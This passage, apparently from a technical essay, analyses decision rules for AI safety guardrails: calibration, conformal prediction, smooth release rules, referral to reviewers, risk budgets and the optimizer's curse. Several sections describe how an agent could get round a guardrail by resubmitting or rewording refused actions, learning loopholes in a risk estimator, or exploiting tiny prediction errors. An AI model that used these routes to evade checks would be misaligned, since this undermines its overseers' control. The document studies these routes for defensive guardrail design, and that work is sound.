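James Joyce, in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), accepts that the set should widen. The answer makes heads depend entirely on a claim about which there is no evidence, so the coin's fairness no longer determines the probability of heads. But someone who follows the worst-case rule may still accept a favourable bet on heads before hearing the answer and reject it afterwards, whichever answer comes, and so would do better not to hear it. Committing to a policy in advance avoids this loss too.

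The ends of an interval can be as hard to justify as a single probability, and under the worst-case rule the upper end can determine the decision. Walley replies that the bounds are minimum commitments. Someone unsure where to put them can widen the interval, which loses precision but claims nothing false.

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), Walley also proposed a way to calculate the bounds. After k harms in n cases, the probability that the next case will be harmful lies between

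k/(n+s) and (k+s)/(n+s),

where s controls how quickly the interval narrows. He suggested a value of 1 or 2. With no data, the interval runs from 0 to 100%. With s = 2 and 24 harms in 3,200 cases, as in the earlier test, it runs from 0.75% to 0.81%, so the guardrail should release such actions. The choice of s is still somewhat arbitrary, but it matters less as the data accumulate.

### Robust decisions from partly calibrated forecasts

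A predictor that has passed only some calibration tests also leaves open many possibilities for the true frequencies behind its predictions. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, look for the decision rule with the best worst-case result over all the frequencies consistent with the tests.

The best rule is to act as if the predictions were correct when they are fully calibrated, and to ignore them and always take the safest action when they have passed no tests. Kiyani and colleagues prove that acting as if the predictions were correct is already the best rule once they are right on average among the cases assigned to each action, which is the stronger version of decision calibration described earlier. Passing further tests doesn't change the best rule. One predictor can meet this condition for several users at once.

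For a guardrail, the expected loss from trusting the predictions depends only on the average frequencies of harm among the released and the refused actions, so it is the same whatever the frequencies behind individual predictions. Every prediction might be exactly right, and in that case no other rule does better than trusting them. Therefore, no other rule can have a better worst case.

An operator whose predictor meets this condition therefore doesn't need a margin to guard against worst-case expected costs. However, the condition must hold exactly, and a real test leaves some uncertainty about both averages. The decisions can also still be poor when the condition holds. After the earlier correction to its group averages, the predictor that halves every probability meets the condition, but the guardrail still has a regret of 5,000 units. The operator cannot avoid this regret without learning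 more than the two averages.

Sometimes a developer knows only that the predictions are right on average within certain bins. The robust rule then treats every case as having its bin's average probability. In the screening example, a bin from 0.5% to 1.1% has an average of 0.8%, so the guardrail releases every action in it, including one with a prediction of 1.05%. The robust rule can therefore be less cautious than a rule that uses each prediction as it stands.

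Kiyani and colleagues also tested a robust rule based on a weaker property that ordinary training often provides, which is that errors are uncorrelated with the predictions. They applied it to choosing capacity for a bike-sharing service and deciding how much to invest in housing. On ordinary test data, the robust rule's average utility was lower than that of trusting the predictions, by about 2% for bike-sharing and 4% for housing. Under the distributions least favourable to trusting the predictions, it was 5% and 7% higher, respectively. An operator who expects conditions to stay the same would therefore do better to trust the predictions in these tasks, while one who fears an unfavourable change might accept the small loss from using the robust rule.

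### Prediction sets for risk-averse decisions

Some decision-makers care less about the average result than about having a high probability of avoiding bad outcomes. *Conformal prediction* gives them a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In the simplest form, the developer scores held-out cases with known outcomes, giving a higher score the lower the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The developer then sets a limit so that slightly more than 95% of the scores fall within it. For a new case, the set includes every outcome whose score is within that limit. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones.

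Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that such sets suit people who want the highest utility they can secure with a given probability. The best rule for these people is to choose the action whose lowest utility across the outcomes in the set is highest.

One test of the method used chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four possible actions. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility but meant doing nothing in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The set-based rule with 98% coverage reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

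The choice of utilities explains part of this difference. If every patient either has COVID-19 or is healthy, these utilities make doing nothing the best choice until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. If missing a case is really a critical mistake, it should have a much larger penalty, and the ordinary rule would then also miss fewer cases.

A rule that looks only inside the set ignores how bad the excluded outcomes are. Suppose an action has a 4% probability of harm and its 95% set contains only "no harm". The rule releases the action, and would do so even if the harm cost a million units. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this by minimising the worst expected loss consistent with the set's coverage. For each action,

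worst expected loss = I + a × (O − I),

where I is the largest loss inside the set, O is the largest loss outside it and a is the probability that the set misses the true outcome. The second term counts only if O is larger than I.

In this example, releasing the action has a worst-case expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 units, compared with 1 unit for refusing it, so the guardrail refuses. If the set contains only "no harm", the guardrail should release the action only if a is below 1/99, which is almost the original cutoff. The coverage level therefore has to depend on the losses. If releasing a harmful action caused a loss of 99,999 units, a would have to be about 1 in 100,000, and certifying that level with standard conformal prediction takes about 100,000 held-out cases.

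Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for coverage that holds in each individual case, but conformal prediction generally guarantees coverage only on average. If doctors operate on 5% of patients, for example, a 95% guarantee over all patients could hold even if every operation went badly. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action, across the cases in which the decision-maker takes it.

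This is harder to achieve because changing the sets also changes which cases receive each action. Zhu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each action and prove that their method still gives a guarantee from a finite sample. The method can be too cautious, choosing a safe default when a specialised action would have been better. On two real datasets, it reduced failures for individual actions compared with earlier conformal methods.

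A guardrail may not be useful even with a separate guarantee for each action. In the screening example, the set "no harm" is correct for 99.75% of the actions. A guardrail that assigned this set to every action and released them all would meet a 99% guarantee, both overall and for the released actions, but it would let through all of the 10,000 actions that each have a 20% probability of harm.

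## Replacing the sharp cutoff with a graded rule

A safety margin moves the cutoff but leaves it sharp, so a tiny change in q can still switch an action from always released to always refused. The log-odds refusal rule that Bengio and colleagues propose also has a sharp cutoff. An operator can soften the jump by releasing actions with a probability that falls smoothly as q rises, adding random noise to q before applying the cutoff, or referring a middle band of cases for a further check.

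### A release probability that falls smoothly

The *logistic rule* releases an action with probability

r(q) = 1/(1 + e^((q−c)/τ)),

where τ sets the width of the transition. With a cutoff of 1% and τ = 0.1 percentage points, the guardrail releases 73% of actions with a prediction of 0.9%, half of those at 1%, 27% at 1.1% and 0.7% at 1.5%.

The slope of this curve is −r(1−r)/τ. Since r(1−r) is never more than a quarter, a change in q moves the release probability by at most the size of that change divided by 4τ. Here, changing q by 0.02 moves the release probability by at most 5 percentage points, compared with up to 100 under a sharp cutoff.

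The rule causes some regret even when the predictions are exact. In the screening example, its wrong choices among the 40,000 actions around the cutoff add up to about 626 units of regret. It also refuses about 48 of the 950,000 safest actions by chance, which adds 47 units, for a total of about 670. Doubling τ to 0.2 points raises the total to about 8,400 units, because the guardrail then refuses some 6,700 of the safest actions. An operator who needs a wide transition can avoid nearly all of those refusals by applying the rule to the log-odds of q, where the safest actions are much further from the cutoff.

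A linear rule, under which the release probability falls steadily from 100% at q = 0.8% to zero at q = 1.2%, is no more sensitive to q than the logistic rule with τ = 0.1. It loses less, only 267 units, because it has no tails.

### What the smooth rule buys

Smoothing gives little protection against a uniform distortion. If the predictor understates the risks around the cutoff by 0.1 points, regret rises by about 180 units under the logistic rule, compared with 200 under the sharp cutoff.

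The graded rule helps when many predictions are close to the cutoff and errors tend to put them on the wrong side of it. Suppose a predictor reports 0.99% for 10,000 actions with a true probability of 2%, and 1.01% for 10,000 harmless ones. A sharp cutoff gets every decision wrong, for a regret of 20,000 units, twice the regret from treating all the actions alike. The logistic rule releases 52.5% of the first group and 47.5% of the second, for a regret of 10,500 units. The predictor still doesn't improve decisions about these actions, but using it is now only slightly worse than ignoring it.

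The rule also limits how far a predictor can steer decisions with tiny errors. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a reference probability of 1.01%, and the predictor reports 0.99% for each. The sharp cutoff lets the whole plan through. Under the logistic rule, with a separate random draw for each step and no second attempts, the chance that all 20 pass is about 1 in 400,000.

Larger manipulations are harder to stop. In the earlier grouping example, the guardrail released 9,899 harmful actions when it relied on a calibrated predictor with access to every outcome. Against the logistic rule, the predictor's best strategy is to lower the harm rate in the group to about 0.8%, and the guardrail then releases about 7,000 harmful actions. Its loss falls from 980,000 units to about 810,000, even though it now refuses about 120,000 harmless actions. A smooth response also doesn't make steering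 hard to learn. Tang and colleagues extended their persuasion algorithm to receivers that respond this way, and it still finds a nearly optimal predictor for the sender.

### When a single release could be catastrophic

For any one action, choosing at random never has a lower expected loss than the better of the two choices, because its expected loss is an average of theirs. The advantages above appear only over many actions, or against a predictor whose errors have a pattern. They matter little if one release could cause an explosion. The operator would have to explain why the guardrail released an action it had rated too risky, and the only explanation would be a random draw.

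An agent could also resubmit a refused action until it passes. At a prediction of 1.5%, a hundred attempts have a 49% chance of at least one release. The guardrail can prevent this by drawing once per action and keeping the result, but the agent might still get a new draw by rewording the action.

A one-sided ramp avoids random releases above the cutoff by lowering the release probability from 100% at a prediction of 0.6% to zero at 1%. The limit on sensitivity is the same as before. With exact predictions, this ramp loses about 1,070 units, four times as much as the symmetric ramp, all from needless refusals.

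### Noise that hides tiny differences

Adding noise to q and then applying a sharp cutoff also gives a smooth rule. If the noise has a logistic distribution of width τ, the result is exactly the logistic rule. But noise added once to a published prediction protects all its users, whatever their cutoffs.

Hartline and colleagues use a kind of noise developed for *differential privacy*, a method of publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's data went into them. Differential privacy requires that a slight change in the input barely change the probabilities of the possible outputs. Here the noise hides slight differences between predictions.

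The near-50 forecaster, which predicts 50.01% on dry days and 49.99% on rainy ones, is 0.0001 away from calibration. For that distance, one of their methods adds noise with a typical size of 1.4 percentage points. A noisy forecast of 51%, say, is almost equally likely to have started as 50.01% or 49.99%. It rains on between 49.6% and 50.4% of the days that receive any given noisy forecast. Someone who used to make the wrong choice about the umbrella every day is now wrong on about half of days, as if every forecast had been 50%.

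For any predictor at distance ε from calibration, Hartline and colleagues measure *decision loss* against the nearest calibrated predictor, for anyone whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Their proof imagines adding the same noise to both predictors and bounds two losses:

- Noise of average size σ makes the calibrated predictor less accurate, which costs at most 2σ.
- The two noisy predictors give nearly the same distribution of reports. Replacing one with the other therefore costs at most an amount proportional to ε/σ.

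More noise increases the first loss and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when σ is proportional to √ε, and this minimum is also of order √ε.

In general, no other post-processing can do better by more than a constant factor. Suppose a forecaster says 40% on half of days and 60% on the other half. On nine days in ten, chosen at random, the forecast matches the true chance of rain. On the remaining days, it always rains after a forecast of 40% and never after 60%. A predictor that repeated the forecasts on the first group of days and said 50% on the rest would be calibrated, and its average distance from the forecaster would be 0.01. Someone who used it to bet on the weather would be right 59% of the time. But someone who sees only the original forecasts can't tell which days are which, so they can be right at most 54% of the time. The difference of 0.05 is half the square root of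 0.01, and Hartline and colleagues prove that such an example exists for other small values of ε.

It is therefore better, if possible, to train for good decisions from the start. For a series of T predictions, the best known methods reduce the distance to calibration to about 1/√T, and adding noise then gives a decision loss of about 1/T^(1/4). Hu and Wu's method, which targets decision loss directly, achieves nearly 1/√T. For a million predictions, the two decision-loss rates are about 0.03 and 0.001, before constants and logarithmic factors. Noise is also unnecessary if the predictor's bias changes smoothly with its prediction, because neighbouring predictions then cannot have opposite errors.

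The amount of noise in the theorem has to protect users at every cutoff, so a guardrail with a low cutoff should not use the same amount. In the screening example, noise of 1.4 percentage points would make the guardrail refuse nearly half of the 950,000 safest actions.

### Smooth responses to nonlinear losses

Smoothing can also make predictions easier to test. Suppose a predictor forecasts the amount of damage an action will do, and the operator considers two million dollars more than twice as bad as one million. The expected loss depends on more than the expected damage. One remedy is to forecast m features of the outcome, chosen so that every user's loss is a weighted sum of them. An example is the chance that damage exceeds each of several amounts. But the number of features needed, m, may be enormous or even infinite.

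Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that if users always take the action with the lowest predicted loss, testing decision calibration requires a number of cases that grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of features. A sharp boundary between two actions can split m suitably chosen predictions into any two groups. Some user's boundary may therefore pick out exactly the cases biased in one direction, even though the biases look like random noise in the sample.

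The barrier disappears if users choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × predicted loss). The number of cases needed then doesn't depend on m, and the same approach can correct a predictor without increasing its squared error. With A actions, this rule raises the predicted loss by at most (ln A + 1)/β. For a guardrail with two actions, it is the logistic rule again with τ = 1/(β(K+L)), so τ = 0.1 points corresponds to β = 10. This bound is then 0.17 units per action, far above the actual average increase of 0.0007.

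The barrier does not affect a guardrail that only distinguishes harm from no harm, because its expected loss is already linear in p. The barrier applies to testing a predictor, not to building one that passes the test, because a predictor that always reports the average outcome will pass.

### When to refer a case

Referral softens the choice between releasing and refusing without any randomness. Suppose a check costs R units and, like the earlier perfect reviewer, always reveals the right decision. Referral is the cheapest option when R is below the expected costs of both releasing (pL) and refusing ((1−p)K), that is, when

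R/L < p < 1 − R/K.

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems in which all mistakes are equally bad. With K = L = 1, the band runs from R to 1−R, so the system should refer a case whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds R. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires only knowing which of the three regions p falls in. If R is 0.2, for example, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

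The band exists only if R is less than KL/(K+L), which is 0.99 units in the screening example. At R = 0.5, the guardrail should refer actions with probabilities between 0.505% and 50%. With exact predictions, it refers about 49,800 actions, and its expected loss, including the checks, falls from 52,005 units to about 34,400.

Each edge of the band is a new sharp cutoff, but an error there causes less regret than the same error at the original cutoff. Putting an action on the wrong side of the lower edge causes a regret of L times its distance from that edge, or 0.99 units per percentage point. At the upper edge the regret is K times the distance, or 0.01 units per point. The two add up to the 1 unit per point at the original cutoff. If both mistakes were equally bad, each edge would have half the original sensitivity, but in a guardrail against serious harm the lower edge has nearly all of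 it. If the predictor understates the borderline risks by 0.1 points, the guardrail releases 4,000 actions that it should have checked, and the regret is 198 units, compared with 200 without referral.

The operator can do much better by moving the lower edge to a place with few cases. Lowering it from 0.505% to 0.3% sends about 200 more actions for checking and costs half a unit in total. The 0.1-point understatement then reverses no decisions. The operator can also put a ramp in the same gap, so that the guardrail releases everything up to 0.1%, refers a gradually rising share between 0.1% and 0.5%, and refers everything from 0.5% to 50%. The release probability is then no more sensitive to q than under the logistic rule with τ = 0.1. With exact predictions, the ramp costs half a unit plus the cost of the checks already needed, compared with 670 units for the logistic rule. The random draw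 decides only whether an action gets a check. Neither change helps with the ten hidden actions, which still pass unchecked at a prediction of 0.1%.

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) likewise found that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images.

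### Referral in AI guardrails

Several recent guardrails run a cheap classifier first and send doubtful cases to a more expensive one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their first classifier is a *probe*, which is small and reads the internal activations of the model it protects. When the probe's score falls between two thresholds, a language model decides instead. One such combination had a lower error than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Beyond the referral rate with the lowest error, sending more cases to the expensive classifier increased the error, so that classifier also made mistakes. They also note that a band extending equally far on both sides of the cutoff is simpler but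 not optimal, as Chow's rule implies when one kind of error is worse than the other.

The position of the band matters a great deal when harm is rare. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a monitor that does additional computation only when its score is between some value and one minus that value. This centres the band on 50%, which suits cases where both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With a band from 10% to 90%, the guardrail in the screening example would check the actions with a 20% probability of harm and none of those near its 1% cutoff. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested sending the cases with the highest, lowest or middle scores to a monitor that uses more computation, but advises against selecting cases around the median in a deployed system. In the screening example, the median action has a 0.01% probability of harm, far below the cutoff.

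A band can also be too wide. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that with a cutoff of 15%, a margin of 5 points referred only borderline cases, while a margin of 15 points referred everything from 0% to 30%, and those referrals took up most of the running time. In the screening example, a band of one point on either side of the cutoff would refer 990,000 of the million actions.

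Chow's rule also needs adjusting for reviewers who make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches a share h of harmful actions and never refuses a harmless one. The lower edge then rises to R/(hL), and referral is worthwhile only if

R < h × KL/(K+L).

Human reviewers can have a very low h. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. At these rates, a human check in the screening example would be worth at most 0.13 units and an automated one 0.88. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but users of the product also approve 97%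 of its permission requests.

Referring more cases can lower h. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. An operator who widens the band to be careful may get worse checks on the cases that matter most.

Claude Code's auto mode now sends most decisions to classifiers instead of people. According to InfoQ (2026), it classifies actions in two stages, allowing safe ones and sending ambiguous ones for more checks. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, so to carry them out the user has to leave auto mode or run the command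 personally.

Any referral also needs a safe default while the case waits. In Bengio and colleagues' design, withholding an answer can trigger a fallback policy, and they say that an agent's guardrail needs a conservative action for when the proposed one looks too risky. For the hospital drug pump, the default might be to sound an alarm that brings a nurse, rather than to give either the old dose or the new one.

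## Adding up risk over many decisions and selected proposals

A guardrail can make the right decision about every action and still let through many harms. In the screening example, a guardrail with exact probabilities releases the 950,000 safest actions, each with a 0.01% chance of doing harm. That is a hundredth of the cutoff, but together they are expected to cause 95 harms. The guardrail also releases 20,000 actions with a 0.5% to 1% chance of doing harm, which are expected to cause another 150.

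Accepting this total is correct if L is right. Refusing the 950,000 safest actions would prevent 9,405 units of loss but add 949,905. If each harm adds 99 units of loss regardless of how many others occur, minimising the expected loss of each decision also minimises the expected total. But harms can make each other worse, for example when several failures at once overwhelm the people who repair them. An operator may also have promised to keep the chance of even one harm below some limit.

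Tiny risks can break such a promise. If a guardrail makes a million independent releases, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Keeping the total to 1% would require a risk of about 1 in 100 million per release. Larger risks add up over far fewer decisions. In the exploding-bandit experiment, 25 actions with a 10% risk of death each give a 93% chance of death overall. Keeping that total to 10% would require limiting the risk to about 0.42% per action.

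### One release and a whole deployment

Bengio and colleagues (2026) distinguish α, their limit on the rise in log-odds from a single release, from A_safe, their limit for the whole deployment. They state that keeping each release within α does not guarantee that the deployment stays within A_safe, because many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. The developer has to check or assume that the A_safe limit is met for the particular harm and deployment.

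The gap can be enormous, partly because the rule for one release holds the treatment of all other queries fixed. Suppose a million answers each carry an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, and the background risk is also one in a million. If the guardrail releases all of them, the overall chance of disaster is about 63%, and the log-odds are about 14 higher than if it released none. But if it is going to release all the others anyway, releasing one more raises the log-odds by less than 0.000002, far below a limit of 0.69. The million separate increases sum to only about 1.6, so adding them up would greatly understate the combined increase.

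Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment needs a proven relation between the separate changes and the total, which they leave to future work. If the developer can assess a fixed list of queries in advance, one solution is to compare releasing each answer with withholding it, while withholding all later answers in both cases. Each comparison then starts where the previous one ended, so the changes add up exactly to the total.

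### Risk budgets

A *risk budget* is a total allowance that many decisions share. The simplest method is to divide it equally. The chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the harms are related, so a million releases at 1 in 100 million each have at most a 1% chance of causing any harm. But equal shares waste part of the allowance whenever an action carries less risk than its share.

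Suppose the operator in the screening example allows 100 expected harms in total. To refuse as few actions as possible, the guardrail should release the safest ones first. The 950,000 safest actions account for 95 expected harms, which leaves room for about 980 more actions with risks just above 0.5%. This lowers the effective cutoff from 1% to about 0.52%, which would be correct if L were about 190. An operator who insists on this limit is therefore treating each harm as nearly twice as bad as before.

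The guardrail now refuses about 19,000 more actions, including about 130 harmless ones for each harm it prevents. To get below 95 harms, it would have to start refusing the safest actions, and would then refuse about 10,000 harmless ones for each further harm it prevented.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, proposes that minimising the risk a guardrail leaves must make the system less useful or harder to use. This is true when an operator only moves the cutoff, but a better predictor can reduce both harms and needless refusals. The paper measures the remaining risk as the share of harmful outputs that the guardrail accepts, which does not limit the total number accepted. At 1%, a guardrail accepts 100 of 10,000 harmful outputs, and 10,000 of a million.

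Releasing the safest actions first requires knowing all the proposals in advance. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail that uses up its risk budget as an agent works. Before each step, it estimates the *tail risk*, meaning how bad the unlikely worst outcomes could be. If the estimate is below the remaining budget, it allows the step. If the two are equal, it allows the step and then stops the task. If the estimate is higher, it rejects the step, returns to the previous state, rules out that action and draws another to check. One weakness is that an unimportant early step can use up the budget that a valuable later step needs.

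Under a budget, errors can also matter even if they would never reverse a decision under a fixed cutoff. If the 950,000 safest actions each really had a 0.02% chance of doing harm, releasing them would still be right at a cutoff of 1%. But these actions alone would cause an expected 190 harms, which exceeds the budget of 100. Averages like this are fairly easy to check, because a sample of 100,000 of these actions would contain about 20 harms instead of the predicted 10.

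### Steps that depend on one another

Adding up risks works only if each estimate accounts for what has already happened. Suppose the agent that manages the hospital's drug pumps proposes to raise a dose by 5%. One such increase may be harmless, but 20 in a row multiply the dose by about 2.7. *DreamGuard* (2026) addresses this problem with a guardrail that keeps a running summary of the agent's past actions and observations. The guardrail scores immediate danger and accumulated danger separately.

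Training on single responses leaves a similar gap. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn conversations, proves that two models can have identical losses on a standard training objective while their risks over a whole conversation differ by as much as the number of turns. Limits on single responses bound the total under certain conditions, including that the training examples cover the situations that carry most of the risk, among them those the newly trained model will create.

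Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested guardrails for agents that operate a computer, on both single actions and whole tasks. The best guardrail correctly classified 79.9% of 324 single actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. They then gave an agent 45 ordinary tasks in environments they had altered to make an unsafe shortcut available. The agent completed 17 tasks unsafely without a guardrail and 15 with the best one. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The effect was probably small because the guardrail was right about only half of the 58 test actions that came from tasks of this kind.

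### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a guardrail releases 10,000 actions, each with a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000. In the first case, the predictor's errors are independent, and each action's true risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000. In the second, the predictor relies on a single assumption for all the actions, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every action has a risk of 10 in 10,000. Otherwise, none has any risk.

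| | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one harm | 63% | 10% |
| Chance of ten or more harms | about 1 in 9 million | 5.4% |

If losses add up, independent and shared errors are equally bad. If a single harm would be a disaster, independent errors are worse. If disaster takes many failures, as with the mental-health chatbot, shared errors are far worse, and a calculation that assumes independence will miss nearly all of the risk.

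A shared error is easier to stop once it starts to cause harm. An operator who halts all releases after the third harm prevents most of the damage, provided that harms are discovered quickly and three harms are tolerable.

### Why approved proposals are riskier than they look

So far the actions have been given in advance, but an agent can also make many proposals and carry out whichever the guardrail approves. Suppose it makes 100 bad proposals, and each has a 1% chance of being approved because the predictor underestimates its risk. If the errors are independent, the chance that the guardrail approves at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the proposals are so similar that they all share one error, the chance stays close to 1%.

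In the OSGuard experiment, the agent could revise a refused proposal up to twice. The reported scores imply that the best guardrail missed about three in ten unsafe actions in the single-action test. If all three proposals were unsafe and the misses were independent, at least one would pass about two thirds of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a guardrail tends to judge similar proposals the same way and its explanations for refusing may lead the agent to propose something safer.

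Approved proposals are disproportionately those whose risk the predictor underestimated. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposals, 900 have a 20% probability of harm and 100 have a 0.5% probability. The predictor reports 0.5% for one in a hundred of the dangerous proposals and is otherwise exact. On average, the guardrail approves the 100 safer proposals and nine dangerous ones. The average risk across these 109 proposals is 2.1%, about twice the cutoff, so refusing everything would have been better.

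The same error rate does much less damage in the screening example, where only 1% of the actions are dangerous. The guardrail would release 100 of the dangerous actions, raising the expected number of harms from 245 to 265. The safety of the approved actions therefore depends on the share of proposals that are dangerous as well as on the error rate.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study the general form of this problem. When a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

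*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best one, whose average error is zero.

Suppose the options are all equally good, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. With three options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten by 1.54. According to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, 30 options give about two. The effect is weaker when the options really differ. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after finding an error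 in their simulation.)

Errors that all the options share also weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option is overestimated 75% of the time. If they are identical, this falls to 50%, and the average overestimate is zero. Shared errors can therefore make a large total harm more likely while reducing the overestimation that selection causes.

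*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, stresses that the curse does not mean the choice itself is bad, and describes a version with many two-way decisions, like those of a guardrail. Suppose every action has a true risk of exactly 1%, and the predictor reports 0.9% for half of them and 1.1% for the rest. No decision is wrong, because releasing and refusing both have an expected cost of 0.99 units. But an operator who averages the predicted costs of the chosen options will expect only 0.94 units per decision, about 5% less than the true expected cost.

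### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence about the true value. The decision-maker starts with a prior distribution for the true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. This moves the estimates toward the prior average, with less reliable estimates moving further. If the prior and the description of the errors are right, choosing the option with the best corrected estimate causes no disappointment on average.

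Among the 1,000 proposals, nine of every 109 with a prediction of 0.5% are dangerous, so the corrected probability of harm is 2.1% and the guardrail should refuse them all. If all the estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior, the correction doesn't change their order, so someone who only wants the best option will make the same choice. The correction can still change a guardrail's decisions, because it can move estimates across a fixed cutoff.

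Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker may have no good source for the prior. He proposes choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet a fixed requirement. Suppose a guardrail has a 1% cutoff. A prediction of 0.5% with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points could be too low by five typical errors before the risk reaches the cutoff. A prediction of 0.2% with a typical error of 0.4 points could be too low by only two, so the first proposal is the better choice under this rule, even though its predicted risk is higher. This method needs no prior, but someone still has to estimate the typical errors.

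The Scientist AI's target is the Bayesian posterior, which already includes a prior and would need no further correction if that prior suited the proposals. Selection can still affect the network's remaining errors. If an agent's proposals are unusually likely to be ones where q is too low, the average error over ordinary queries will understate the error among the actions the guardrail releases.

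### When more selection does harm

Selecting more strongly can also make the outcome worse. Suppose an agent makes several proposals, and the operator always carries out the one with the lowest predicted risk. One proposal in 1,000 has a 20% probability of harm but a predicted probability of only 0.0001%. The predictions for the others are exact, and their risks are spread evenly from 0.01% to 1%.

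| Number of proposals | Average predicted risk of the chosen one | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.52% |
| 7 | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 13% |

Choosing from seven proposals instead of one roughly halves the true risk. As more are added beyond that, the set becomes more likely to include a dangerous proposal that looks safer than the rest. The predicted risk keeps falling, so an operator who watched only the predictions would have no reason to stop adding proposals. Taking the first proposal below the cutoff, instead of the one with the lowest predicted risk, would keep the true risk at 0.52% here, because every proposal passes.

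*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews theorems about this turning point. The effect of stronger selection depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true quality of the options or in the errors of the measure used to select them. Stronger selection keeps finding better options if extreme quality is more common, but it can stop helping and then start to do harm if extreme errors are more common. The theorems cover only certain families of distributions.

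Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a measure of what people want leaves out many things that can go wrong. Since nobody can tell in advance where the turning point is, they want developers to limit optimisation, either by stopping it early or by restricting what a model can represent. They do not measure which case applies to any real system. But an operator can easily take the same precaution by limiting how many proposals an agent may submit for each task.

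### Proposers that learn from refusals

An agent that learns from refusals changes the mix of actions that the guardrail judges. Maier and colleagues describe the general effect, called *performativity*, in which a deployed model alters the data it later receives. Their example is a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its users do.

For a guardrail, the change is likely to be greatest near the cutoff, because a refused action only has to move just below it to pass. In the screening example, the 0.1-point understatement led to 4,000 wrongful releases, all with predictions between 0.9% and 1%, and a regret of 200 units. Suppose the agent revises its refused actions, and 20,000 of the new versions have predictions spread evenly over the same band. The same error then leads to 24,000 wrongful releases and a regret of 1,200 units. An operator using the density measured before the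 agent learned would still expect a regret of 200 units, and the constants in the margin condition would also be out of date.

Some revisions make an action safer, while others only lower its predicted risk, and the predictions alone are not enough to tell which has happened. If revisions moved the predictions for just 100 of the actions with a 20% probability of harm below the cutoff without changing that probability, those actions would add 1,900 units of regret. In their paper on cautious guardrails, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

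An operator can at least measure the change by counting first proposals and revisions separately, checking the outcomes of a sample of each, and repeating both after every update to the agent. A second check also helps if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If it catches nine in ten of the bad proposals the first check misses, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through falls from 63% to about 10%. If the agent also learns from the second check's refusals, the operator has to remeasure the share that check catches.
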